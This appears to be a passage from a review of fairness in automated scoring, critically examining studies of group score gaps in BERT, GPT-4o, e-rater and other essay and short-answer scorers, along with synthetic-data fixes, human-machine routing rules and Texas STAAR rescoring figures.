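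Guo et al. found no bias when they trained on 30,000 or 1,000 answers, whichever mix they used, but saw a possible problem with 200. At that size, the model trained on ELL answers alone produced a smaller raw gap between the groups, but only because it scored answers poorly and bunched everyone's scores together.

The result for 1,000 answers is weaker than it sounds because it is based on only five questions. All five gaps would change in the same direction by chance one time in 16, so even that outcome could not have reached the usual 5% significance level.

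Zhang, Johnson and Ruan (2024), in *Investigating Sampling Impacts on an LLM-Based AI Scoring Approach*, also studied short science answers, from 13 questions on a state test. They compared random training samples of about 1,000 answers with samples of about 550 with equal shares from four racial and ethnic groups. Hispanic students wrote about half of all answers, so balancing cut their examples from roughly 500 to 140. Even so, QWK was at least 0.75 on 11 of the 13 questions under every sampling method, and balancing neither improved nor worsened fairness overall. Most differences between groups at the same true score were below 0.1 points on a 0-to-2 scale.

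The balanced training sets were smaller as well as different in mix, so the smaller sample may have cancelled out a benefit from balancing. On one question, every model underscored Asian students, but one of the balanced versions did so noticeably less. In the other balanced version, Zhang and colleagues cut the validation set, which developers use to choose among stages of training, to about 140 answers. The overall SMD was then about 0.15 or higher on four questions, so having too few validation answers can also do harm.

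These sample sizes are small by older standards. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2015 in which scorers based on short word sequences kept improving as the training set grew from 100 to 3,200 answers. BERT needs fewer scored answers, probably because it has already learned a great deal about language before it is trained on them.

An earlier paper, *AI Gender Bias, Disparities, and Fairness* (Latif, Zhai and Liu, 2023), compared BERT and GPT-3.5 models trained on answers to six science tasks from boys only, girls only, or both. The mixed training sets had over 900 answers per task, the girls' sets about 450 and the boys' sets about 360. The three kinds of model did not differ significantly in accuracy. For BERT, the largest difference between boys and girls in true or false positive rates was 0.042 with mixed training, 0.107 with boys' answers and 0.074 with girls'. The mixed model looks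 fairest, but it also had at least twice as many training examples, so the larger sample may explain the smaller gap better than the balance of boys and girls does.

Single-gender training narrowed the score gap in Latif and colleagues' BERT results, although they conclude that it widens the gap. Raters scored girls 0.096 points higher than boys on average. The gap was 0.108 for the mixed BERT model, 0.074 for the boys-only model and 0.060 for the girls-only model. Only the boys-only GPT-3.5 result supports their conclusion, and its gap of 0.121 is barely wider than the 0.115 from mixed training.

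### Adding the answers that are missing

A group can have plenty of examples overall but very few at the top of the scale. On a typical question in the California Science Test data that Wang and colleagues used, only 3.76% of ELL answers had the top score. A model that can detect ELL writing will have been trained almost entirely on low-scoring examples of it, and may learn to treat the style itself as a sign of a weak answer. This consistently biases the model against strong ELL students, whereas a general shortage of ELL answers could push their scores in either direction.

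Wang and colleagues call the result bias amplification, which means that a model widens a difference already present in the human scores. They measure it with the share of each group that gets the top score. If raters gave the top score to 20% of other students' answers and 4% of ELL answers, and the model gave it to 20% and 3%, the difference would grow from 16 to 17 percentage points, an amplification of 0.01. The measure can also be written as

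amplification = (FP − FN for other students) − (FP − FN for ELL students)

where FP is the share of a group's answers that the model wrongly raises to the top score, and FN is the share that it wrongly denies the top score. Without any correction, amplification was between 0.007 and 0.016 on the five questions in the experiment, which widened the raters' differences by 3% to 9%.

Their method, BRIDGE, uses GPT-4o to create the missing answers. GPT-4o takes the scientific content of a top-scoring answer by a non-ELL student and rewrites it in the language patterns of a real ELL answer. A second model then estimates whether each result came from a real student, and the developers keep only those it rates above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. These answers enter the training set with the top score, although no human has rated them.

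The training sets were small, with about 1,400 answers per question. Only about 5 to 26 of these were top-scoring ELL answers, according to the published counts. Wang and colleagues added 20 more, using either BRIDGE or one of three alternatives. The table averages their results over the five questions. The excess gap is the machine's raw gap minus the raters' raw gap, in score points.

| Added answers | Excess gap | Amplification | Accuracy | QWK |
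|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0142 | 0.0119 | 91.2% | 0.933 |
| Copies | 0.0141 | 0.0117 | 91.4% | 0.934 |
| GPT-4o paraphrases | 0.0165 | 0.0131 | 91.2% | 0.933 |
| New real answers | 0.0084 | 0.0090 | 91.2% | 0.933 |
| BRIDGE | 0.0055 | 0.0067 | 91.2% | 0.932 |

Adding twenty new real answers removed about 40% of the excess gap, and BRIDGE removed about 60%, with almost no change in agreement. Paraphrases of the existing answers helped no more than copies did, which suggests that the training data needed more varied strong ELL answers, not just more weight on the existing ones. The difference between BRIDGE and adding real answers is about one standard error across the random seeds, so it could be due to chance. BRIDGE's improvement over adding no answers is about three standard errors.

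The results varied by question. On the fourth question, amplification was 0.0156 without added answers and 0.0170 with either real or BRIDGE answers. On the first, BRIDGE cut the excess gap from 0.0279 to 0.0079, but only to 0.0154 when the researchers skipped the filter. Filtering also made a difference on the third question, where spot-checks had found that more of the synthetic answers were poor.

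Amplification can fall without the model getting better at recognising strong ELL answers. Suppose raters give the top score to 40 of 1,000 ELL answers, and the model misses 10 of those and wrongly promotes 4 others. If training on more top-scoring ELL answers makes it wrongly promote 10 instead of 4, but it still misses the same 10 strong answers, its total matches the raters' total and that group no longer contributes to amplification. Comparing the FN rate for ELL students before and after the correction would show whether the model misses fewer strong answers.

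It is also doubtful that BRIDGE would work for essays, which Wang and colleagues have not tested. They warn that content and style may not be separable when language is part of what the test measures. A science rubric can award full marks for a correct explanation in imperfect English, but essay raters count grammatical errors. If a developer gave the top score to an essay with many ELL grammatical errors, the scorer would learn to ignore those errors, and its agreement with raters could fall.

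### Adding or removing essays

Balancing the training set for essay scoring predates fine-tuned language models. Zhang (2013), in *The Impact of Sampling Approach on Population Invariance in Automated Scoring*, compared ways of choosing GRE essays to train the e-rater engine. Choosing equal numbers from each language group gave the most even results across groups, both in agreement with raters and in how scores related to other measures. A feature-based engine has few weights to estimate, so the benefit may have come less from relieving a shortage of data for some groups than from weights that compromise among groups whose features relate differently to scores.

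In *Fairness in Automated Essay Scoring*, Schaller, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained scorers for German students' essays on samples skewed by ability. They measured no bias, but accuracy was very low for the students left out of training. Both can be true because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a group's average. Leaving out an ability group probably does more damage than including fewer essays from an ethnic group, as Zhang and colleagues did, because the training data may then contain hardly any essays at one end of the scale.

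ETS researchers also tried adding synthetic essays. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, used 12,875 essays from PERSUADE 2.0 and held back 2,000 of them to evaluate a small version of DeBERTa-v3. White students had written 47% of the training essays and Asian students 4%. The researchers showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o sets of five essays with the same score, all by students from one racial or ethnic group. They asked the models to guess the group, then write new essays in that style that would earn a specified score. That score became the label, so no human rated these essays either.

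The researchers separated out the essays whose group the model had guessed correctly, and added only essays meant to represent groups other than white students. In the table, a positive SMD means that the scorer gave higher scores than the raters.

| Essays added | Number | QWK | Overall SMD | SMD across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.826 | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.18 |
| GPT-4, correct guess | 1,249 | 0.826 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
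| GPT-4, wrong guess | 2,764 | 0.829 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, correct guess | 1,182 | 0.825 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, wrong guess | 3,035 | 0.833 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

The synthetic essays mostly corrected an error that all groups shared, although Badola and colleagues regard the sharp fall in SMDs as a reduction in bias. The original model overscored every group by nearly the same amount, and the differences between groups did not narrow. The highest and lowest group SMDs were 0.03 apart before the essays were added and between 0.03 and 0.07 apart afterwards. Scores for white students also moved much closer to the raters', although none of the added essays represented them.

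Subtracting a constant from the original model's scores would also have removed its overall SMD of 0.153. That SMD adds about 1.2% to the denominator of QWK, so removing it would raise QWK from 0.826 to about 0.836, slightly above the best result with synthetic essays. The group SMDs and QWK show no sign that the synthetic essays improved scoring for the smaller groups more than this adjustment would have.

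For both language models, training sets built from wrong guesses gave better agreement than those built from correct ones, but the wrong-guess sets had more than twice as many synthetic essays. A correct guess was also largely luck, because GPT-4 tended to answer "Asian" and GPT-4o "white", whichever group's essays they had seen. With the correct GPT-4 guesses, SMD for the smallest category, mixed-race and other students, fell from 0.18 to 0.05 and QWK rose from 0.808 to 0.823. Better representation of that group is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the set contained only six essays for it.

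Badola and colleagues do not know why the scores changed. Perhaps the synthetic essays deserved higher scores than their labels, which would teach the scorer to mark more severely. The researchers also chose the best stage of training using the same 2,000 essays on which they report results, so differences of a few thousandths in QWK mean little.

It is also unclear whether too few examples had caused a problem in the original model. Its QWK was 0.836 for white students and between 0.806 and 0.811 for the other groups. Badola and colleagues attribute this gap to white students' large share of the data. But Hispanic students wrote 28% of the training essays and Asian students only a small part, and the two groups had almost the same QWK. QWK also depends on how widely a group's scores vary. If machine scores varied as much as human scores within each group, the MSE was about 0.65 for Asian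 students, 0.42 for Hispanic students, 0.38 for white students and 0.37 for Black students. Asian students may therefore have had the least accurate scores, though only 98 of them were in the evaluation set. Mixed-race and other students made up a similarly small part of the training data, but their MSE was about the same as Hispanic students'.

### What more data cannot repair

There is fairly good evidence that scarce data causes some unfairness in scoring short science answers. Adding new real answers narrowed the excess gap without lowering agreement, so a developer who measured a trade-off on the smaller training set could have mistaken a lack of examples for a conflict between fairness and agreement. But the excess gap was tiny to begin with, and once the training set reached about 1,000 answers, very different mixes gave similar results. Essays contain more varied language and are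 scored on longer scales, so they may need more examples, but no experiment here has varied only the number of real ELL essays. ASAP 2.0 has roughly 3,000 ELL essays, enough to compare training sets with 200 and 1,000 of them.

Large, balanced samples do not remove every gap. Loukina and colleagues trained their speaking-test engine on about 20,000 answers from a balanced sample, but it still scored Japanese speakers lower than equally rated Spanish speakers by more than rater error could explain. A feature that favours one group, like the one in the invented two-feature scorer, does so however much data the developer has, so the developer has to improve the features or accept some loss of agreement. More data also does not remove the shrinkage caused by imperfect features.

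A scorer trained on extra essays can also learn the raters' errors. Iverson, in *Impact of Rater Bias on Essay Grade Population Invariance*, simulated biased raters and compared ways of sampling essays. Sampling equal numbers from each group recovered writers' abilities better than simple random sampling, but the amount of error in the scores depended heavily on the kind of rater bias simulated. If raters consistently mark one group too low, a model trained on more of their scores will learn that bias more precisely, and its measured agreement with them will rise.

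## Comparisons of finished scoring models, including large language models

The experiments on training methods and training data mostly changed one scorer and measured the effect. Other studies run several finished scorers on the same essays and record each one's agreement with the raters and its score gaps between groups. These comparisons can show whether more accurate scorers tend to be fairer, but not how much agreement a developer would lose by removing the gap from any one scorer, because the scorers differ in features, design and training data.

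### Nine scorers on the PERSUADE essays

For *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, Yang and colleagues rebuilt nine published scoring methods and ran them on 20,626 PERSUADE essays from 12 prompts. Five of the methods were prompt-specific and learned from about 1,400 essays per prompt. The other four were cross-prompt and learned only from essays on the other 11 prompts. For each method, Yang and colleagues counted the prompts on which group membership had a statistically significant effect on OSA (size of errors), OSD (average error) and CSD (error at equal human scores). Economic status had the most such effects and gender relatively few. The table gives the counts for economic status, with methods in order of QWK:

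| Method | Type | QWK | OSA | OSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (three layers) | prompt-specific | 0.811 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| CNN-LSTM-ATT | prompt-specific | 0.789 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| R2BERT | prompt-specific | 0.777 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| SVM, reduced features | cross-prompt | 0.744 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SKIPFLOW-LSTM | prompt-specific | 0.739 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| SVM, all features | prompt-specific | 0.733 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
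| PAES | cross-prompt | 0.680 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Rank-SVM | cross-prompt | 0.579 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| TDNN | cross-prompt | 0.450 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The support vector machines (SVMs) are an older type of model that uses handcrafted features. The reduced SVM leaves out essay length and word sequences, and keeps features that matter for any prompt, such as grammatical errors and readability. It had only one significant effect in 36 tests, but its QWK is 0.067 lower than BERT's, so neither model is better on both measures.

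More accurate methods tended to have fewer OSD effects and more CSD effects. QWK has a rank correlation of −0.63 with the number of OSD effects and +0.54 with the number of CSD effects. Neither correlation is statistically significant with only nine methods, but the opposite signs fit the conflict between OSD and CSD in least-squares scorers. Seven of the nine methods had significant effects on one measure but not the other. The many OSD effects for Rank-SVM and TDNN are also consistent with shrinkage in scorers that predict poorly.

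The counts are a rough measure. With 12 prompts and a 5% significance level, a method with no group effect would have a significant result on 0.6 prompts on average. BERT had three CSD effects and the SVMs had none, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

SKIPFLOW-LSTM, a neural network that measures how well sentences fit together, has an ordinary QWK, but both the size and the average of its errors differed between poorer and better-off students on ten prompts. On most of these prompts, its OSA and OSD were almost identical (0.111 and 0.112 on one, 0.051 and 0.052 on another). This can happen if nearly all the errors are about one point in the same direction, but no other method showed this pattern, so the rebuilt model may have a fault.

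Yang and colleagues conclude that prompt-specific models are more biased by economic status than cross-prompt ones. For OSA and OSD, this conclusion depends entirely on including SKIPFLOW-LSTM. Without it, the prompt-specific methods show an OSD effect on an average of 0.5 prompts, compared with 2.25 for the cross-prompt methods. For CSD, the conclusion holds with or without SKIPFLOW-LSTM.

The paper also doesn't make clear which students had the larger errors. Yang and colleagues report the difference in mean absolute error between better-off and poorer students. They define positive values as bias towards the privileged group, but discuss the results as if positive values favoured the other group. If they subtracted the poorer students' error from the better-off students' error, SKIPFLOW-LSTM's value of −0.312 means its errors were about 0.3 points larger for poorer students. That still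 wouldn't show whether those students' scores were too high or too low.

Yang and colleagues cite only two earlier studies of bias in essay scorers. In one, *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage*, Litman and colleagues (2021) compared a model based on handcrafted features with two neural networks. They used private data from a single prompt, so other researchers could not check whether the differences in bias held elsewhere.

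### Marking up essays before scoring them

Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that can read long essays, on PERSUADE essays in four formats. In some formats, software had first marked the parts of the argument, such as claims and evidence, or the errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar. Ormerod trained each version ten times and reported an SMD for every group:

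| Text given to the model | QWK | Reported SMD, ELL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain essay | 0.860 | −0.59 |
| Argument marked | 0.868 | −0.60 |
| Errors marked | 0.858 | −0.62 |
| Both marked | 0.866 | −0.54 |

Marking both appears to improve agreement and fairness together. But the most accurate version did not improve the ELL figure, and it isn't clear what that figure measures. Ormerod's formula subtracts human scores from machine scores, so the figure would mean that an accurate scorer rated ELL writers more than half a standard deviation lower than human raters did.

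The figures look more like each group's distance from the average for all writers. For Asian and Pacific Islander students, the plain-text model's figure is +0.44. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, raters gave Asian American students an average of 4.3 on about half of the PERSUADE essays, compared with 3.7 for all students. That difference is roughly half a standard deviation. If Ormerod's figures measure distance from the overall average, the change from −0.59 to −0.54 doesn't show whether ELL scores moved closer to the raters' scores or further away.

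### A feature-based engine and three language models

Large language models can score essays from instructions alone, and their agreement with raters varies widely. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) compared three of these models with PEG on a test set of 541 essays by American pupils in grades 3 and 4, with total scores from 6 to 30. PEG is a scoring engine that uses more than 800 linguistic features and was trained on a large set of earlier essays by pupils of the same age.

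The language models agreed much more closely with human raters when given detailed instructions. With only the task, the rubric and a request to reason step by step, QWK was 0.46 for GPT-4o, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the results after Huang and Wilson also told the models to act as experienced raters of this age group and gave them five scored essays. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between ELL and other pupils.

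| Scorer | QWK, all | QWK, other pupils | QWK, ELL | Extra absolute error for ELL | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.69 | +0.69* | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | −0.21 | 1.0%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.61 | −0.35 | 1.6%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.9%* |

The most accurate scorer, PEG, has the largest disparity in error size and the smallest CSD. Huang and Wilson read the CSD results as a sign that the language models have subtler inequities that PEG lacks. The difference between 0.6% and 0.9%, which fall on either side of the significance threshold, is weak support for that conclusion. They also define OSD as a difference in absolute error, whereas Loukina and colleagues use signed error. Huang and Wilson's CSD builds on the same definition, so none of their measures shows whether ELL pupils' scores were too high or too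 low.

Lower QWK for ELL pupils doesn't necessarily mean larger errors. GPT-4o's squared errors were almost the same size for ELL and non-ELL pupils, so its QWK was probably lower for ELL pupils because their scores varied less. PEG's errors were larger for ELL pupils, but this may partly reflect the essay question. The analysis pooled two grades, and ELL pupils were 32% of the third graders, who wrote about national parks, and 46% of the fourth graders, who wrote about crabs.

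### GPT-4o and Asian American writers

The Hechinger Report article describes a June 2024 draft analysis by the ETS researchers Johnson and Zhang, who published *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024) later that year. They gave GPT-4o 13,121 PERSUADE essays and the raters' scoring guide, but no scored examples. GPT-4o's average score was 2.8, and the raters' was 3.7. GPT-4o scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the raters did, and white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower.

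Johnson and Zhang do not know what caused the extra deduction, but shrinkage could account for most of it. Asian American students averaged 0.6 points above the overall mean. If a group-blind scorer's marks rise by only two thirds of a point for each point the raters add, it will deduct about 0.2 points more from a group with that average than from students overall. GPT-4o compressed the top of the scale, giving a 6 to three essays while the raters gave a 6 to 732.

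Shrinkage explains the results for the other groups less well, because it should lower scores least in the groups with the lowest averages. Ormerod's figures suggest that Black and Hispanic students averaged lower than white students on PERSUADE, yet their scores fell by about as much as white students' scores did. Black and Hispanic students may therefore face a further penalty that comparing average deductions does not show. Comparing students with equal human scores, corrected for rater error, could test this.

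Different instructions may remove the extra deduction. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, tested GPT-4o on about 5,200 ASAP 2.0 essays that were not publicly available. They gave it one example essay for each score and told it what percentage of essays had received each score. Its average score for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the raters' average. The two studies used different essays, so the examples may not explain the different results. GPT-4o still gave mostly scores around 3 and 4, and never gave a 6.

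Burleigh and colleagues conclude that bias was minimal, but they treat a difference as practically important only if it is at least half a standard deviation. Testing programs investigate differences of 0.10 or 0.15 standard deviations. Most of their tests also compare GPT-4o's average scores for different groups, and these raw gaps shrink when scores are bunched together, even if the scorer is no fairer. They acknowledge that average differences are not enough to judge a scorer whose scores vary so little.

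The direction of the difference also varies between scorers. The Hechinger Report mentions a BERT-based scorer from a 2021 competition that scored Asian American students higher than the raters did on a reading test. Gayed describes a study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was more lenient than the raters towards all four language groups tested, and most lenient towards German speakers. German speakers are a strong group, so shrinkage would normally lower their scores. But the essays come from the TOEFL collection that Gayed used, and its broad score bands could produce the greater leniency towards German speakers.

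### When a model can guess the writer's background

A language model may be able to infer a writer's background from the essay. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o score 5,592 PERSUADE essays. In separate sessions, they had it predict each writer's gender and whether English was their first language, with "uncertain" as an option. It gave a prediction for gender on 4% to 13% of the essays, depending on the essay question, and for first language on at least 97%.

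GPT-4o correctly guessed whether a writer was a native speaker 75% to 87% of the time. However, about 90% of the writers were native speakers, and on five of the six questions, always answering "native" would have been right more often. On one question, only 26 of the 875 writers were non-native, but GPT-4o made about 115 mistakes, so it must have labelled nearly 90 native speakers as non-native. They may have been weaker writers whose essays contained many language errors.

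When GPT-4o had correctly guessed the writer's language background, that background had an OSD of 5.5% and a CSD of 9.3%. Neither measure was significant when GPT-4o had guessed wrongly or made no guess. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that scoring bias can stem from demographic information in the model.

Another explanation is that sorting essays by whether the guess was right also sorts them by the quality of their English. The correctly guessed essays are by fluent native speakers and non-native writers whose errors are easy to see, while the wrongly guessed ones are by error-prone native speakers and fluent non-native writers. A scorer that reacts to language errors more or less strongly than raters do would therefore have a larger group difference among the correct guesses, even if it inferred nothing about the writers. The essay question may also contribute, because two thirds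 of the non-native writers answered the same one.

The direction of the bias is also unclear from the study. Yang and colleagues write that the scoring error for non-native writers increased when GPT-4o identified them correctly. Their regression has some negative intercepts, so "error" can't mean absolute error, but they don't say whether a positive value means the score was too high or too low.

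### Telling a model to ignore style

Someone using a language model through instructions alone cannot retrain it, but can tell it what to disregard. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They wrote a good answer to each of 20 essay questions, then rewrote it in informal language, with non-native phrasing, and with grammar errors, aiming to keep the content the same. The instructions told the models not to deduct points for grammar, spelling, style, or informal or non-standard English. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average, on a scale from 1 to 10:

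| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six deductions are statistically significant. The same kinds of rewriting made little difference in maths and programming, where the models could check whether the answer was correct.

The instruction did not remove the penalty, but Jadhav and colleagues never ran the models without the instruction, so the experiment cannot show whether it reduced the penalty. The researchers also wrote all the essays themselves, and rewriting an argument in slang can make it less precise.

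Raters on a real writing test deduct something for grammar errors, so a model that fully followed an instruction to ignore those errors could agree with the raters less. It would probably narrow the gap between second-language writers and others, but it would score some essays higher than the raters did. The instruction would improve both agreement and fairness only if the model had been deducting more for grammar errors than the raters did.

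Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found signs of such over-deduction. They tested five open models from the Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS families without giving them scored examples, and the models often marked grammar and conventions more harshly than raters did. Depending on the instructions, the most accurate model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored essays 0.66 to 0.83 points too low on ELLIPSE, whose writers are all English learners. With the full rubric, it scored ASAP 2.0 essays only 0.05 points too low.

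The two collections also have different rubrics, scales and raters, so those figures may not reflect a bias against English learners. ELLIPSE has separate scores for six skills, five of which concern language form, while ASAP 2.0 has one overall score. Kucia and colleagues suggest estimating a model's average error from a small set of human-scored essays and subtracting it. That would correct overall harshness but leave the gap between groups unchanged, because every essay would get the same correction.

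### Do accuracy and fairness rise together?

Among the nine methods tested on PERSUADE, more accurate scorers tend to match the raters' group averages more closely, but they do not tend to show smaller score differences between groups among essays with the same human score. Part of the first pattern is arithmetic, since errors in group averages raise MSE and lower QWK. Shrinkage towards the mean also weakens as accuracy improves.

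Rater error can explain why CSD does not follow the same pattern. In the earlier invented example, group B has 20% of the writers and an average 0.6 lower than group A's, and a fifth of the variance in human scores is random error. Suppose two least-squares scorers are both group-blind given the true score. One has a correlation of 0.63 with the raters and a CSD of about 0.1%. The other reproduces the true score exactly, which gives it a correlation of 0.89 and a CSD of about 1.2%. The more accurate scorer therefore does worse on CSD, even though neither scorer treats the groups differently.

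Significance tests add to the problem because a group difference of 0.1 points is easier to detect when a scorer's errors are small. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, detecting it takes about a third as many essays as it would with a standard deviation of 1.0. Counting significant results therefore penalises accurate scorers, and comparing the size of the differences in score points would be fairer.

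Some comparisons also cover too narrow a range of accuracy to be informative. The eight French scorers that Wilkens and colleagues tested all had a QWK of 0.88 or 0.89. Four of the second-language assessment studies in *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* looked for measurement bias in language models. Two found no significant differences between groups, and two found that the models' severity differed for less proficient learners, which shrinkage alone could cause.

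A cleaner test of whether a group gap shrinks as accuracy improves would vary the accuracy of a single model, avoiding the differences in features and training that complicate comparisons between models. Huang and Wilson could have run this test, because fuller instructions raised GPT-4o's QWK from 0.46 to 0.72 on the same essays, but they tested OSA, OSD and CSD only with the fullest instructions.

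Audits of language models also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o, the model in most of these studies, dates from May 2024. Gayed cites Pack and colleagues (2024), who found that language models' correlations with raters declined between two points in time, possibly because the models had been updated. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed closely with human graders on maths exams, and that several of the largest disagreements were due to clerical errors by the graders. But good results on maths exams are weak evidence about how a model will score second-language writers' essays, because the older models that Jadhav and colleagues tested largely disregarded style in maths yet penalised it in essays.

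## Records from tests in use

Studies that compare finished models evaluate the machine's scores, but on many tests a writer's reported score also depends on a human rater. The reported scores can therefore show all, some or almost none of the group gap in the machine's scores, depending on how the testing program uses the machine.

### e-rater and essays from mainland China

The best-known group difference on a working test is in the scores from ETS's e-rater engine. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared e-rater with human raters by gender, ethnicity and country on the TOEFL and the GRE. The two average scores were almost the same for most groups. The notable exception was mainland China, where e-rater's scores were much higher. ETS researchers saw no such difference in other Asian countries, or even in Taiwan, where people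 also write Chinese, so the writers' first language is unlikely to be the cause.

The proposed explanation is that some test-takers had memorised well-structured passages that would fit almost any question. Raters recognised the passages as off topic, but e-rater gave credit for their grammar and organisation. ETS researchers later found that raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater can therefore give a well-written essay a low score because it doesn't answer the question, while e-rater still adds points for the writing.

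If that explanation is right, adjusting the whole group's scores would be a poor remedy, even though it would improve agreement. Suppose 30% of a group's essays contain memorised passages and score 1.5 points too high, while the other 70% have the correct score. The group's mean error is 0.45. Subtracting 0.45 from every score lowers the group's MSE from 0.675 to about 0.47, but the essays without memorised passages now score 0.45 too low, and the others still score 1.05 too high. Software that detected memorised text and sent those essays to raters could remove the gap and nearly all of the error without using anyone's nationality.

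The GRE essays date from before 2012, so the size of the difference is not a guide to current engines. In more recent guidance, ETS describes scoring with human ratings only, automated scores only, or both, and says the choice depends on the stakes, the essay's weight in the total score, and cost. Johnson (2025), in *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning*, sets out ETS's current principles, which include fairness and transparency.

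### Averaging, checking and routing

ETS has combined human and machine scores in two ways. On the TOEFL, at least one person and e-rater score each essay, according to an ETS statement in TOEFL Resources' *A few more e-rater notes*. If their scores differ by 1.5 points or more on the 0-to-5 scale, another person scores the essay too. ETS then discards any outlier and averages the remaining scores.

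The GRE used e-rater only to check human scores. According to PowerScore, a test-preparation company, as of 2015 a writer received the human score if it was within half a point of e-rater's. Otherwise, a second person read the essay and the writer received the average of the two human scores.

Other programs score most essays by machine and send some to human raters. An invented example shows how much of a machine's bias remains in the final scores under each rule. Human scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is random rater error. The machine's random error also has a variance of 0.2, unrelated to the rater's, and the machine scores one group, a tenth of the writers, 0.5 too high. Raters do not have this bias. For the check, a second person reads the essay when the human and machine scores differ by more than 1.

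| Scoring rule | Group difference | MSE against the true score | Human readings per essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Machine, with a random quarter sent to people | 0.38 | 0.219 | 0.25 |
| One person | 0 | 0.200 | 1 |
| One person, with machine check | 0.04 | 0.161 | 1.12 |
| Average of one person and machine | 0.25 | 0.106 | 1 |
| Two people | 0 | 0.100 | 2 |

Averaging a rater's score with the machine's nearly halves the MSE compared with the rater alone, because the two random errors partly cancel. But the average also includes half of the machine's bias, while the rater's score had none. So fairness and accuracy conflict for a program that can afford only one human reading per essay. A program that pays for two gets an unbiased score with slightly less error than the rater-machine average.

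The program can also give the machine less weight. Cutting the weight from a half to a quarter reduces the group difference from 0.25 to 0.125 but raises the MSE from 0.106 to 0.127. Yao and colleagues' penalised prediction makes a similar adjustment to the weights of individual features.

A check leaves a little bias in the scores because the essays it flags for a second reading are not a random sample. When the machine overscores a group, the check mostly flags essays from that group whose first rater was unusually severe, and fewer whose first rater was too lenient. The second reading therefore tends to raise the flagged essays' scores. In the example, 22% of the overscored group's essays get a second reading, compared with 11% of the others.

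The extra readings make that group's scores slightly more accurate than everyone else's, with an MSE of 0.156 compared with 0.162. ETS found something similar in a GRE trial. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased e-rater to simulate training it on a less able group of test-takers. The need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement on the final writing scores improved. Testing programs can therefore use more rater time to compensate for a biased machine without losing agreement.

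*The Quest for Consistency*, a paper from the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, objects to giving only some essays an extra reading because those students get a more robust scoring process than others. The objection applies to both the GRE rule and routing. When a program sends a random quarter of essays to people, the average group difference falls by a quarter, but three quarters of writers still receive the machine's score with its full bias.

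Which errors the TOEFL rule catches also depends on its 1.5-point threshold. If e-rater scored every essay in a group exactly one point too high, only essays with a further half-point disagreement would go to another rater, and the final scores of most others would be about half a point too high. TOEFL Resources calls 1.5 points a huge difference and warns that memorised passages could raise scores without triggering another reading.

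### Rescoring in Texas

Since December 2023, Texas has run one of the largest routing systems for its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). An automated engine first scores the written answers, and people score at least 25% of them. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports the state's estimate that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers and cost $15 million to $20 million more a year.

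Schools' requests for the state to rescore written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026, human reviewers raised more than 13,300 reading scores. The engine had given the original score in 58% of these cases and people in the other 42%. According to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a fuller reprint of Menchaca's article, the reviews changed the scores of under 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests.

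These figures are weak evidence about group bias because they don't show which students' scores rose, and schools chose which tests to submit. The *News-Journal* reported in 2025 that the state does not allow rescoring to lower a score, so a raised score isn't good evidence that the original scorer was too severe. If a new reading differed from the original score 40% of the time, equally often in each direction, 20% of requests would succeed even though neither scorer was severe. In 2026, about 21% of requests succeeded.

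The 58% also doesn't show that the engine is less accurate than people. The engine scores roughly three quarters of all answers, so if schools had submitted a representative sample for review, reviewers would have raised human scores about twice as often as engine scores. But people score many of the hardest answers, and nobody has published how many of the submitted answers the engine had scored.

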